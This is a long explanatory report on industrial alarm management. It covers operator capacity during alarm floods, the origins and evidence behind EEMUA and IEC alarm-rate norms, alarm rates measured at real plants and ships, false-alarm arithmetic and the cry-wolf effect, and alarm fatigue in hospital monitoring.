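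### What operators give up first

When operators don't have time to handle every alarm, they have to choose what to neglect. Both Louisiana groups first cut the time they spent on low-priority alarms, which is how priorities are supposed to work. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, 24 of the professionals' alarms were low priority, so neglecting them freed most of their time. At Milford Haven, where engineers had set 87 per cent of the alarms to high priority, the same strategy would have freed hardly any time.

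Operators also shorten their diagnosis. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which seven alarms came up at once. The skilled operator seemed to use no more than four of them, and often only one. He chose the most probable explanation from a small set and checked selected readings. This method is quick and usually works, but it favours familiar faults. At Three Mile Island, the operators' familiar explanation for the rising water level was wrong.

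Acknowledging an alarm takes one press of a button, so operators can keep doing it long after they have stopped working out what the alarms mean. Stanton and colleagues cite a finding that when an alarm switches on and off repeatedly, operators tend to acknowledge it before they find out where it comes from. On an old panel of lit tiles, an acknowledged alarm looks like all the others, so the operator loses the easiest way to find it.

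Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes an experiment at Sasol's synthetic fuel plants in Secunda, South Africa, that directly tested operators' understanding during alarm floods. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) also cover the research in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*. Each of 45 working console operators faced six simulated floods, which lasted eight to ten minutes and averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes. For each problem they noticed, operators had to identify the equipment involved, the important alarms and what had gone wrong.

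Before the test, the researchers taught every operator to pick one area of the plant from an overview, filter the alarm list to show only that area, work out the pattern, record the answer, and then acknowledge the area's alarms together. Operators who followed this strategy more closely scored significantly better. Many went back to habits from their own control rooms, such as acknowledging alarms one at a time from the full list. Some of these operators believed they were doing better that way because they were aware of fewer alarms and did not know what they had missed.

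The 110 alarms included only about 30 different ones and came from six to eleven areas of the plant. An operator who handled each alarm separately would have had five or six seconds for each, while one who handled one area at a time would have had about a minute or more per area, enough for some diagnosis. The correlation does not prove that the strategy caused the higher scores, since better operators may have found it easier to follow. But it shows why the number of alarms acknowledged is a poor measure of how well an operator is coping.

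Overloaded operators also monitor less of the plant. An article in Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) describes attention tunnelling, in which an operator concentrates so hard on one area that they don't respond to alarms from another. This is most dangerous when a second fault develops while the operator is handling the first. Nuclear researchers have tested that situation in simulators.

### Experiments in nuclear control rooms

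Much of this research took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which had a full control room simulator. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000) reviews the earlier experiments. In one from 1985, seven crews of two worked through 12 simulated scenarios. They detected 81 per cent of the events that came early in a scenario but only 51 per cent of those that came late, when many alarms were already active. Filtering out about half of the alarms made little difference, but the researchers had changed the display at the same time, so they could not separate the two effects.

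Japanese researchers had more success with a system that coloured alarms by importance and lowered the priority of redundant ones. Nine crews of three operators using it identified the first fault no faster than with an ordinary alarm system, but they detected a second fault significantly faster in three of the four scenarios and took control action sooner in two. The researchers concluded that the system made crews less fixated on the first fault. Another experiment, which Stanton and colleagues cite, cut alarms by 80 per cent, but operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control.

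O'Hara, Brown and colleagues tried to resolve these conflicting results. They brought six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland to Halden and trained them on the simulator for about two days. Each crew then worked through 16 scenarios of 30 to 45 minutes. Half the scenarios were relatively simple, such as a turbine trip, and the rest were more complex, such as a ruptured tube in a steam generator.

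The researchers varied how many alarms the crews saw. In some runs, the crews saw every alarm. In others, software removed nuisance alarms, which cut the total by about half. In the rest, it also removed redundant alarms, such as a high-level alarm once the alarm for an even higher level was active, which brought the reduction to about three-quarters. The researchers also used three different displays. One showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles in fixed positions. Another combined fewer tiles with a message list. The third showed the important alarms on diagrams of the plant, alongside a list.

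The researchers scored each run by how closely the state of the plant and the crew's actions matched what experts considered ideal. They also stopped each scenario three times, blanked the screens, and asked the operators what the plant had been doing, what it was doing, and what it would do next. The operators also rated their workload during these breaks.

All the crews detected the faults and handled them effectively, and cutting the alarms by three-quarters made little difference. No alarm design significantly affected the score for the state of the plant. The few effects on crews' actions and workload mostly depended on the complexity of the scenario. Yet ten of the twelve operators ranked the largest reduction first, and all twelve ranked the unreduced alarms last.

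The operators' comments help explain this. Many said that when there were too many alarms, they abandoned the message list and looked only at the tiles. They were reluctant to scroll to alarms off the screen, and most stopped scrolling when they were busy. One operator said that once he recognised the disturbance, he stopped using the alarm system and worked from the plant diagrams. Crews with too many alarms could get their information elsewhere, so the number of alarms mattered less. O'Hara and colleagues also point out that all the alarm systems they tested were well designed.

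This result shows a limit of the utilisation formula, which treats every alarm as a separate job. The Halden crews mostly used alarms as evidence about a single disturbance, and once they understood it, further alarms from the same cause needed little work. Such a crew could see 100 alarms and still be well below full utilisation.

The experiment does not show that the alarm rate is harmless. It had only six crews, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The crews also had a rich set of screens, and the researchers suggested repeating the experiment in a conventional control room, where operators depend more on alarms. Operators at Milford Haven had no overview of the process, so they could not have abandoned the alarm list as safely.

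### Capacity under different conditions

The experiments support a range of capacities, and the formula shows how much capacity changes with the conditions. The table gives the number of alarms one operator could handle in ten minutes if each alarm takes 20 seconds, 49 seconds or two minutes. The 20-second figure is close to the Louisiana operators' times, and the 49-second figure comes from the training videos. The two-minute figure is an assumption for alarms that each need a proper diagnosis, like Stanton's overheating pump.

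| Time available for alarms | 20 seconds each | 49 seconds each | 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (100%) | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| Up to the 80% ceiling | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| Up to the ceiling, with other duties taking 30% | 15 | 6 | 2 or 3 |

Two researchers from the same programme have given quite different advice, and the table shows how both could be right. Harvey and his co-authors recommend at most one alarm per minute, which suits inexperienced operators or alarms that take about 49 seconds to handle. *How to Build a Better Operator* (Hand, 2012) reports a talk in which Strobhar called ten alarms in ten minutes very conservative and suggested that 20 to 25 in ten minutes might be manageable with better operators and displays. The 80 per cent ceiling allows about that many if each alarm takes 20 seconds and the operator has no other duties. An operator who also has to coordinate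 repairs by phone would fall behind at that rate.

The number of separate problems matters as much as the number of alarms. Thirty alarms from one pump failure that the operator has already recognised may need less work than five alarms from five unrelated faults. A fixed threshold such as ten alarms in ten minutes is a useful warning that an operator may be overloaded, but it does not measure any particular operator's capacity. To estimate that capacity, a plant would have to time its own operators as they handle realistic upsets alongside their usual duties, and check whether they understood the alarms they acknowledged.

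## Where do the norms for alarms per operator come from, and do plants meet them?

Most process plants judge their alarm rates against two norms. During steady operation, an operator should receive fewer than one new alarm every ten minutes on average. After a major upset, the operator should receive no more than ten in the first ten minutes. Both figures come from a 1999 British industry guide, which predates the timing study and the Louisiana experiments. Some plants meet the first norm, but hardly any meet the second.

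### The survey for the Health and Safety Executive

The Milford Haven explosion helped prompt HSE to commission a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson carried it out, and HSE published it in 1998 as contract research report 166. They visited 15 plants, collected questionnaires from 96 operators and reviewed more than 100 publications, according to *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a study for the ship classification society Lloyd's Register.

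In an interim paper, *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, Bransby and Jenkinson (1997) reported significant shortcomings at a number of the plants. They also found methods that had already improved alarm systems elsewhere, and thought measurable targets were valuable for managing such improvements. According to Human Factors 101, the final report concluded that Milford Haven's alarm problems were widespread in industry and preventable.

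Reising and Montgomery put the average alarm rate in HSE's survey at about five in ten minutes. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, gives an industry average of two to four, citing the same survey and a later edition of the guide. On either figure, the typical operator was getting at least twice as many alarms as the norm for steady running would soon allow, so the norm was a goal for plants rather than a description of existing practice.

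### From a British guide to an international standard

During the survey, Bransby and Jenkinson discussed alarm management with the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British body for companies that run industrial plant. This led to EEMUA Publication 191, a 1999 guide to designing, managing and buying alarm systems. Atkinson describes it as substantially based on the survey report.

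The table shows the 1999 guide's ratings for different alarm rates, as Reising and Montgomery reproduce them. The guide left two gaps, which their study team filled with the bands marked by an asterisk. The hourly and daily columns are converted from the ten-minute figures.

| Plant condition | New alarms per operator in ten minutes | Per hour | Per day | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | Fewer than 1 | Under 6 | Under 144 | Very likely to be acceptable |
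| Steady running | 1 to 2 | 6 to 12 | 144 to 288 | Manageable |
| Steady running | 2 to 5* | 12 to 30 | 288 to 720 | Possibly over-demanding |
| Steady running | 5 to 10 | 30 to 60 | 720 to 1,440 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| Steady running | More than 10 | Over 60 | Over 1,440 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | Under 10 | – | – | Should be manageable, unless several alarms need a complex response |
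| First ten minutes after a major upset | 10 to 20* | – | – | Possibly hard to cope with |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | – | – | Hard to cope with |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | – | – | Excessive, and operators are very likely to abandon the system |

One alarm every ten minutes adds up to 144 a day, and two add up to 288. Some companies and publications use rounded targets of 150 and 300 a day. The daily figures apply to a console that runs around the clock, so an operator on a twelve-hour shift would get about 72 of the 144 alarms. The norm for upsets has no sensible daily equivalent, because ten alarms every ten minutes would add up to 1,440 a day, ten times the target for steady running.

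EEMUA revised the guide in 2007, 2013 and 2024. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), still has separate tables for the long-term average alarm rate and for major upsets. It also has a table of maximum alarm rates for each priority, and describes four states of an alarm system: overloaded, reactive, stable and robust. The IChemE Safety Centre, drawing on the 2013 edition, explains that a robust system works reliably in upsets as well as in normal running. Its operators trust it and have time to read and understand every alarm.

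The American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. Its main addition was a life cycle for alarm management, which starts with a written statement of what the alarms are for and continues through rationalisation, design and operation to monitoring and audit. The American committee's co-chairs, Donald Dunn and Nicholas Sands, then led the work on an international version, IEC 62682, which came out in 2014. According to ISA, this version dropped criteria specific to one country, and the American committee used it as the starting point for the 2016 revision of ISA-18.2.

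The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 strengthened the requirements for control systems to include the functions needed for good alarm management, according to Chemical Engineering's *Revised ISA alarm management standard approved by ANSI*. The edition also added requirements for packaged systems (equipment that arrives with its own controls and alarms). Dunn and Sands were then to lead an update of the international standard based on ISA's new text, and IEC published the second edition of that standard in December 2022. ISA planned to begin work on the next version of ISA-18.2 in 2023.

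All three documents give similar figures, but these are not independent estimates, because each committee built on the work of the one before. VanCamp observes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the measures had hardly changed in the fifteen years after the first EEMUA guide.

The 2014 edition of IEC 62682, which Schliemann-Haug reproduces in part, rates an average of about one alarm in ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and about two as the maximum manageable. EEMUA's norm for upsets covers the first ten minutes after a major upset, so staff have to know when the upset began. The IEC flood targets cover every ten-minute period in at least 30 days of data, and software can count the alarms in each period automatically. No period should contain more than ten alarms, and the console should be in flood no more than about 1 per cent of the time.

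The target for the maximum is stricter than the percentage target. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, and 1 per cent of them is 43, or just over seven hours. A console could therefore spend seven hours a month in floods and still meet the percentage target, even though it missed the target for the maximum in every flood.

Regulators have given these documents more force than voluntary guides normally have. HSE wrote the foreword to each of the first three editions of the EEMUA guide. In 2007, it warned that inspectors may look for evidence that a site applies the guide's principles or something equally effective. Atkinson considers the guide and the American standard effectively mandatory for high-hazard industries. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) write in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* that British sites that could cause a major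 accident must show HSE that their alarm systems follow best practice.

### The evidence for the norms

VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee who worked for the control system supplier Emerson, writes that the published targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. He recommends the targets as a starting point for plants new to alarm management, and suggests that plants survey their own operators and study their own floods before settling on a target. He also calls for more research to validate the figures.

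Atkinson traces how another of EEMUA's targets lost its warnings over successive editions. In the HSE survey's questionnaire, operators sorted alarms into five categories, from those that needed action to nuisances. Bransby and Jenkinson combined the answers into a score, using weightings they admitted were "fairly arbitrary". The 1999 guide set a target of less than 2.0 for this score. It omitted the remark about the weightings but warned that the target came from industrial experience, not theory. The 2013 edition kept the target but dropped that warning.

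Atkinson then tested the questionnaire on operators from a British plant. In a simulator, 13 operators rated the same 28 alarms in one scenario, and six operators rated the same 23 alarms in another. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two groups scored 0.18 and 0.20. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. The operators barely agreed on which alarms were useful, so a target for the average score means little, yet the target became established in a respected guide without anyone having tested it. The alarm rates don't have this problem, because software can measure them reliably.

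The norm for upsets has gained some support since 1999. The training videos and the Louisiana students' results are both consistent with a limit of about ten alarms in ten minutes. But the experienced operators at Louisiana handled considerably more alarms, so the evidence supports ten as a cautious limit, not as the point where people fail.

The evidence on the highest band, over 100 alarms, is less direct. The guide predicts that operators will abandon the alarm system at this level. The Halden operators who gave up on a crowded message list fit that prediction, but some of the Sasol operators made good use of their alarm system in floods of that size.

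None of these experiments supports the norm for steady running. At 49 seconds each, one alarm in ten minutes takes 8 per cent of an operator's time and two take 16 per cent. The Louisiana students performed almost identically at one alarm and at ten. If capacity were the only concern, a plant could allow several times as many alarms.

There are other reasons for a low figure. The IChemE Safety Centre assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, act, and see the reading begin to recover before being ready for the next alarm. That is much longer than 49 seconds because it includes waiting for the plant to respond, when the operator may be free to do something else. The EEMUA guide points out that an operator's other duties often severely limit how much alarm work is acceptable. Both reasons are sensible, but neither explains why the limit should be one alarm rather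 than three.

The American nuclear industry has a standard with a stronger experimental basis, though it covers the time operators need to act and not how many alarms they receive. Schliemann-Haug describes how the American Nuclear Society's standard 58.8 originally took its times from simulator measurements and records of real events. Since 2019, it has required each plant to compare the time operators need with the time available:

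margin = (time available − time needed) ÷ time available

The margin has to be at least 50 per cent when engineers estimate it during design, and at least 20 per cent when the plant tests it. If operators have ten minutes before an action would be too late, the estimated response time can be at most five minutes and the measured time at most eight. The plant has to run the test at least three times, with different operators and more than one crew. IEC 62682 has no comparable test. According to Schliemann-Haug, on this point it only requires auditors to ask operators whether they have enough time to respond.

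### One figure for every plant

Members of the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a Honeywell-led research group of refining and chemical companies, complained that EEMUA's norms were "devoid of context". The norms are the same regardless of the size of the unit, the complexity of the process, the level of automation, or whether the operator spends the rest of the shift watching the screens or arranging repairs. The IChemE Safety Centre accepts part of this criticism. It advises that the targets suit large process plants with central control rooms, and that other sites may need to adjust them.

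Reising and Montgomery partly tested whether context matters, because their study for the consortium recorded more than 30 measures for each console as well as its alarm rate. They chose 14 that seemed likely to influence the rate. Few if any were strongly related to it individually, but a combination of five explained about half of the variation in alarm rate between consoles. Rates were lower where engineers had rationalised more of the alarms, where the automatic control was more sophisticated, and where staff more often reviewed the ten most frequent alarms. Rates were higher where more alarms were standing.

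The fifth, unexpected result was that consoles whose staff checked the average alarm rate more often tended to have higher rates. Reising and Montgomery take this as a sign that measuring the rate does not reduce it unless somebody also fixes the worst alarms. Plants may also check more often because they have a serious alarm problem.

The numbers of control valves, measurements and configured alarms were among the 14 candidates but not the final five. So a large console did not necessarily have a high alarm rate, and size alone does not explain why a plant misses the norm. This does not answer the consortium members' complaint, because the analysis measured how many alarms operators received, not how many they could handle. An alarm may take longer to diagnose on a complicated unit even if alarms come no more often.

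Hunter and colleagues object to relying on alarm rates at all. Software can report the average rate, the peaks and the mix of priorities, but these figures are weak evidence of whether an operator can find, understand and act on one critical alarm in time. They argue that a site measuring nothing else may be largely assuming its operators can cope with a serious upset. They propose instead reviewing each critical alarm separately against 35 statements drawn from the EEMUA guide, which takes about 15 minutes per alarm.

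### Alarm rates at real plants

The ASM study is the most detailed comparison of real plants with the norms. Reising and Montgomery analysed 90 months of data from 37 consoles, mostly in North America. The consoles' average rates varied widely, with a mean of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and a median of 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the norm of less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter were in the manageable range between one and two.

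No console kept every ten-minute period below ten alarms. Two came close, with some periods of 11 to 20 alarms but none higher. The other 35 (95 per cent) had periods with more than 30 alarms, and 24 of them had at least one period with more than 100. The 95 per cent figure comes from this study, though other sources may credit it to HSE.

The averages are not typical of the industry. Member companies supplied data mainly from their better consoles, where the figures were easier to obtain, so rates elsewhere were probably higher. But the monthly averages included upsets and shutdowns, so they overstate the rates during steady running. The peaks are hard to interpret because the researchers did not record when upsets happened. The two best consoles may have had excellent alarm systems or just a few quiet months.

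The companies' own accounts show the same difference between the two norms. One site with more than ten consoles cut its average alarm rate by about 75 per cent in six months by regularly tracking and fixing its most frequent alarms. The share of its consoles that met the norm for steady running doubled to about 65 per cent, but alarm rates after major upsets remained high. Fixing a few alarms that sound constantly can greatly lower the average rate, but it does much less to reduce a flood, in which hundreds of normally silent alarms may each sound once.

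Other surveys give much higher averages. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from a British professional body, compares EEMUA's target of 144 alarms a day with actual figures of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals, 2,000 in power and 900 in other industries. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes.

These figures may be unreliable. The Energy Institute took them from Matrikon, a company that sold alarm management software, and does not give the number of plants or the dates. The columns are also somewhat inconsistent. The power industry's 2,000 alarms a day would average about 14 every ten minutes, but the table gives 8. All four industries also have the same mix of priorities, 25 per cent low, 40 medium and 35 high, which looks more like a general estimate than four separate measurements.

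Other suppliers describe similar rates. ABB Review (2007), the journal of a control system manufacturer, says that many plants typically have more than 2,000 alarms a day per operator in normal operation. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, writes that thousands per day or per shift are common at some chemical plants. Companies that sell solutions tend to see the plants that need them, just as the ASM study tended to cover the good ones. The rate at a typical console is probably between the two, above the norm for steady running but well below 2,000 alarms a day.

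Ships have similar alarm systems, but Schliemann-Haug found that no shipping regulator sets a maximum alarm rate for the officer on watch. He also reviews a 2007 field study by Rødseth, Knight and colleagues, which reported an average of 78 alarms an hour in one investigation. That rate, 13 every ten minutes, would count as a permanent flood in a refinery. For the Lloyd's Register study, the newest of these surveys, researchers questioned 65 officers on 15 ships run by ten companies and collected more than 12 years of alarm records.

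The same study recorded 370 alarms in a cruise ship's engine room during a 40-hour voyage, an average of about 1.5 every ten minutes, which would count as manageable under the EEMUA guide. Alarms can come much faster during an upset. A partial blackout on a tanker produced 206 alarms in 115 seconds. When the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power off Norway in 2019, about 1,000 alarms went off in the first ten seconds, and the engineers needed 39 minutes to find the cause and restore the power system.

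### How a good average can hide a flood

Suppose a console's alarm log for one day reads as follows:

- Midnight to 14.00: 14 alarms
- 14.00 to 14.10: 62 alarms
- 14.10 to 14.20: 31 alarms
- 14.20 to 14.30: 12 alarms
- 14.30 to 14.40: 4 alarms
- 14.40 to midnight: 9 alarms

The day's 132 alarms average 0.92 per ten minutes, which meets the norm for steady running. But 105 of them came in a single half-hour. At 49 seconds each, those would have taken nearly 86 minutes to handle.

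This flood could be even harder to notice in a monthly report. If the other 29 days were quiet, the console spent three of its 4,320 ten-minute periods in a flood, or 0.07 per cent of the month, far below the IEC limit of 1 per cent. Of the IEC targets for alarm rates, only the maximum of ten in any ten-minute period would reveal the problem. VanCamp therefore recommends looking at a timeline of the alarm rate as well as the average. In his example, a console averages 16.5 alarms an hour, which is above the target of 12 but below the level at which the plant would take action. Managers might not worry about that average, but the timeline shows long periods at an unacceptable rate.

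A moderate average also does not mean that operators respond to their alarms. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in September 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms. The Energy Institute attributes this to the number of alarms, which was 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. Anyone would have been overwhelmed by 8,500, but 300 to 400 a day is only two or three in ten minutes, slightly above the range that EEMUA calls manageable. At 49 seconds each, they would have taken four to five and a half hours a day. Hunter and colleagues cite another finding of the investigation that may explain more. The plant habitually ran beyond its alarm limits, so many of its alarms went off while it was running as usual.

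## Why do people stop responding to alarms that are usually false?

People stop responding to an alarm when they have learned from experience that it rarely signals a real fault. Most faults are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

Over weeks or months, operators can stop responding to alarms that are usually false, however often the alarms sound. An alarm flood is a different problem, which ends when the alarm rate falls. On Qantas flight 32, the crew faced a flood in which every message was true. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes the opposite case, an air traffic control system in West Africa that gave 315 warnings of aircraft coming too close together in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. Controllers received only about one warning a day, too few to overload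 them, but they had little reason to believe the next one.

The operators at Longford, where many alarms went off in ordinary running, may have had both problems.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a detector checks a pump 100,000 times and a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of checks when there is no fault.

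- In the 100 checks with a fault, it gives 99 true alarms and misses one fault.
- In the 99,900 normal checks, it gives 1,998 false alarms.

The operator hears 2,097 alarms, of which 99 are true. That is 4.7 per cent, or about one in 21. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people use unreliable aids, calls this share the positive predictive value. The general formula is:

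share of alarms that are true = (fault rate × detection rate) ÷ (fault rate × detection rate + (1 − fault rate) × false alarm rate)

The share of alarms that are true depends as much on how often faults occur as on the quality of the detector. If a fault were present in one check in ten, 85 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true. A detector tested where faults are common will therefore look much better than it will in service.

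By contrast, the detector is almost always right when it stays silent, missing a fault in only one of 97,903 silent checks. Across all checks, it is right 98 per cent of the time. An engineer who looks at that figure and an operator who hears 20 false alarms for every true one can reasonably disagree about whether the detector works.

### Moving the threshold

A lower alarm limit misses fewer faults but gives more false alarms (Ugarov et al., 2026, *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*). The table shows this trade-off for the same pump. It assumes that readings from normal and faulty pumps each follow a bell curve with the same spread.

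| Alarm limit | Faults caught (of 100) | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Nearly 100 | Almost none | 9,990 | 1% |
| Original | 99 | 1 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| Higher | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| Higher still | 75 | 25 | 10 | 88% |

Raising the limit from its original level to the next one removes about 1,900 false alarms, but nine more faults are missed. The change is worthwhile if missing one fault is less harmful than about 210 false alarms. Ugarov et al. point out that designers have no guidance on how to weigh missed faults against false alarms, beyond an assumption that the two matter equally. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) reports that manufacturers of hospital monitors deliberately choose settings that give many false alarms, presumably because a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit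 to a patient.

All of this assumes that somebody acts on every alarm.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, a name that Schuler traces to Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Breznitz started with simple experiments on threats that did not come true, then studied how these false alarms affected people's fear, efforts to protect themselves and performance of other tasks. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) reports that public warnings about hazards with many false alarms also become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance.

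When an alarm sounds, control room operators usually have to decide whether to leave other work for it. Bliss (1993) studied this decision in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*. He had 138 students work on computer tasks while alarms interrupted them. The alarms varied in urgency, and 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them were true.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports that about 90 per cent of the students tested matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. When a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of them. The other 10 per cent of students answered all of the alarms or none. Urgency and the difficulty of the students' other task changed response rates modestly.

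Matching, which means answering alarms at the same rate as they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, while a person who answers a random 75 per cent is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

This matching also changes which alarm limit is best. If operators answered exactly the same share of alarms as were true, they would answer 4.7 per cent of the pump's alarms at the original limit and deal with about five of the 99 faults it caught. At the higher, less sensitive limit, they would answer 47 per cent and deal with about 43 of the 90 faults caught, nine times as many. Bliss did not test alarms as unreliable as 4.7 per cent, so this is an extrapolation, but it shows how a designer who tries to catch every fault could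 end up with fewer of them fixed.

People's responses may also depend on whether they can check an alarm. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant alongside another task. The share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When participants had no way to check, most either responded to nearly every alarm or ignored nearly every one, and some ignored at least nine in ten when half or fewer were true. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took extra effort. They started ignoring alarms again when the other task became more demanding.

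### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways an operator depends on an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is leaving the equipment alone while the alarm is silent. In a simple version of the theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed faults reduce reliance. An operator whose pump alarm is often false will be slow to answer it, while one whose alarm has missed faults will keep checking the pump even when the alarm is silent.

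Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, studied people flying a simulated drone with an aid that warned them of faults. They watched the ground less when the aid missed faults, and if it gave false alarms, they were slower to look at the instruments when it sounded.

A later experiment suggests that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no aid. The others had an aid that was perfect, one that gave 32 false alarms, or one that missed 32 of the 40 out-of-range readings.

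| Aid | Average time to report a failure | Sensitivity in telling failures from normal readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Misses failures | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |
| Gives false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |

Students with the false-alarm aid did worse at monitoring the gauge than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93 per cent of its true alarms, so they had not stopped listening, but they took longer to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first. While the aid was silent, they also steered worse than students with the perfect aid, even though the false-alarm aid never missed a failure and its silence could be trusted. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

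In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it gave more false warnings, but did better at their main task, which resembled flying, possibly because they spent less time on the alerts.

In Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier experiments, people were more likely to follow an alarm without checking it when more of the alarms were true (a regression coefficient of 0.74), and they trusted silence more when it more often meant that nothing was wrong (0.89). They checked more as reliability fell, so less trust did not always mean less attention.

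### The 70 per cent threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find how unreliable an aid has to be before it is worse than having none. According to Schuler, they took 35 results from 20 studies and compared people's performance with and without an aid. The benefit shrank as reliability fell and disappeared at about 70 per cent. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it. They tended to maintain their performance on their other task at the expense of the aided one.

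Bartlett and McCarley's later paper, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, fits this estimate. Aids improved people's detection when they were 85 or 96 per cent reliable, but not when they were 60 per cent reliable.

The figure is approximate, since reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation between results. It is also easy to misapply, because reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including its decisions to stay silent. The pump detector is 98 per cent reliable in this sense, well above the threshold, yet 95 per cent of its alarms are false. Failures are usually common in laboratory studies, so reliability and the share of alarms that are true are closer there than they would be in a plant.

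### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have the best counts of false alarms outside the laboratory, because patient monitors record so much. Clinicians call the loss of response to these alarms "alarm fatigue". Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every monitor alarm from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days.

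The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two such patients would hear one about every four minutes. Four nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. That percentage does not apply to the other 2.5 million alarms, and one patient with a weak heart signal produced 45 per cent of the alarms they examined.

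Even true alarms often needed no treatment. The researchers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after leaving out one patient whose implanted device was already stopping the episodes. Only 12 of the 168 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12, from six patients, were all life-threatening, and nurses had to find them among nearly 3,900 alarms for the same rhythm.

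Some of the alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute with the alarm limit set at 130, and the monitor gave 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues also describe a 2010 death at another hospital that federal investigators blamed partly on alarm fatigue. No one on the unit remembered hearing the several low heart rate alarms that came before it.

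In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested whether false alarms make nurses slower to respond, which counts like these do not show. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and measured how long a nurse outside the room took to come or look in after a potentially critical alarm. They also counted how many of that patient's alarms in the preceding two hours had needed no action. The table gives the response times estimated by their statistical model.

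| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The trend is clear, but its cause is uncertain. A patient whose monitor sounds constantly may also need more care, and busy nurses respond more slowly even if they trust the alarms. The study was too small to adjust for workload. On the ward, the median response time was shortest, at 8.3 minutes, after 80 or more such alarms. The average rose because some responses were very late, with a quarter taking more than 57 minutes.

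Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that in a larger 2017 study at the same hospital, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to alarms, but less than one minute when the alarm needed action. Only about half of one per cent of the more than 11,000 alarms needed action, according to HealthDay, and slow responses endangered none of the 100 patients. The nurses apparently used what they knew about each patient, as nurses also did in *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019). If the nurses in the 2017 study had simply stopped noticing alarms, they would have been slow to respond to the important ones too. But with so few important alarms, the study could easily have missed an occasional dangerous delay.

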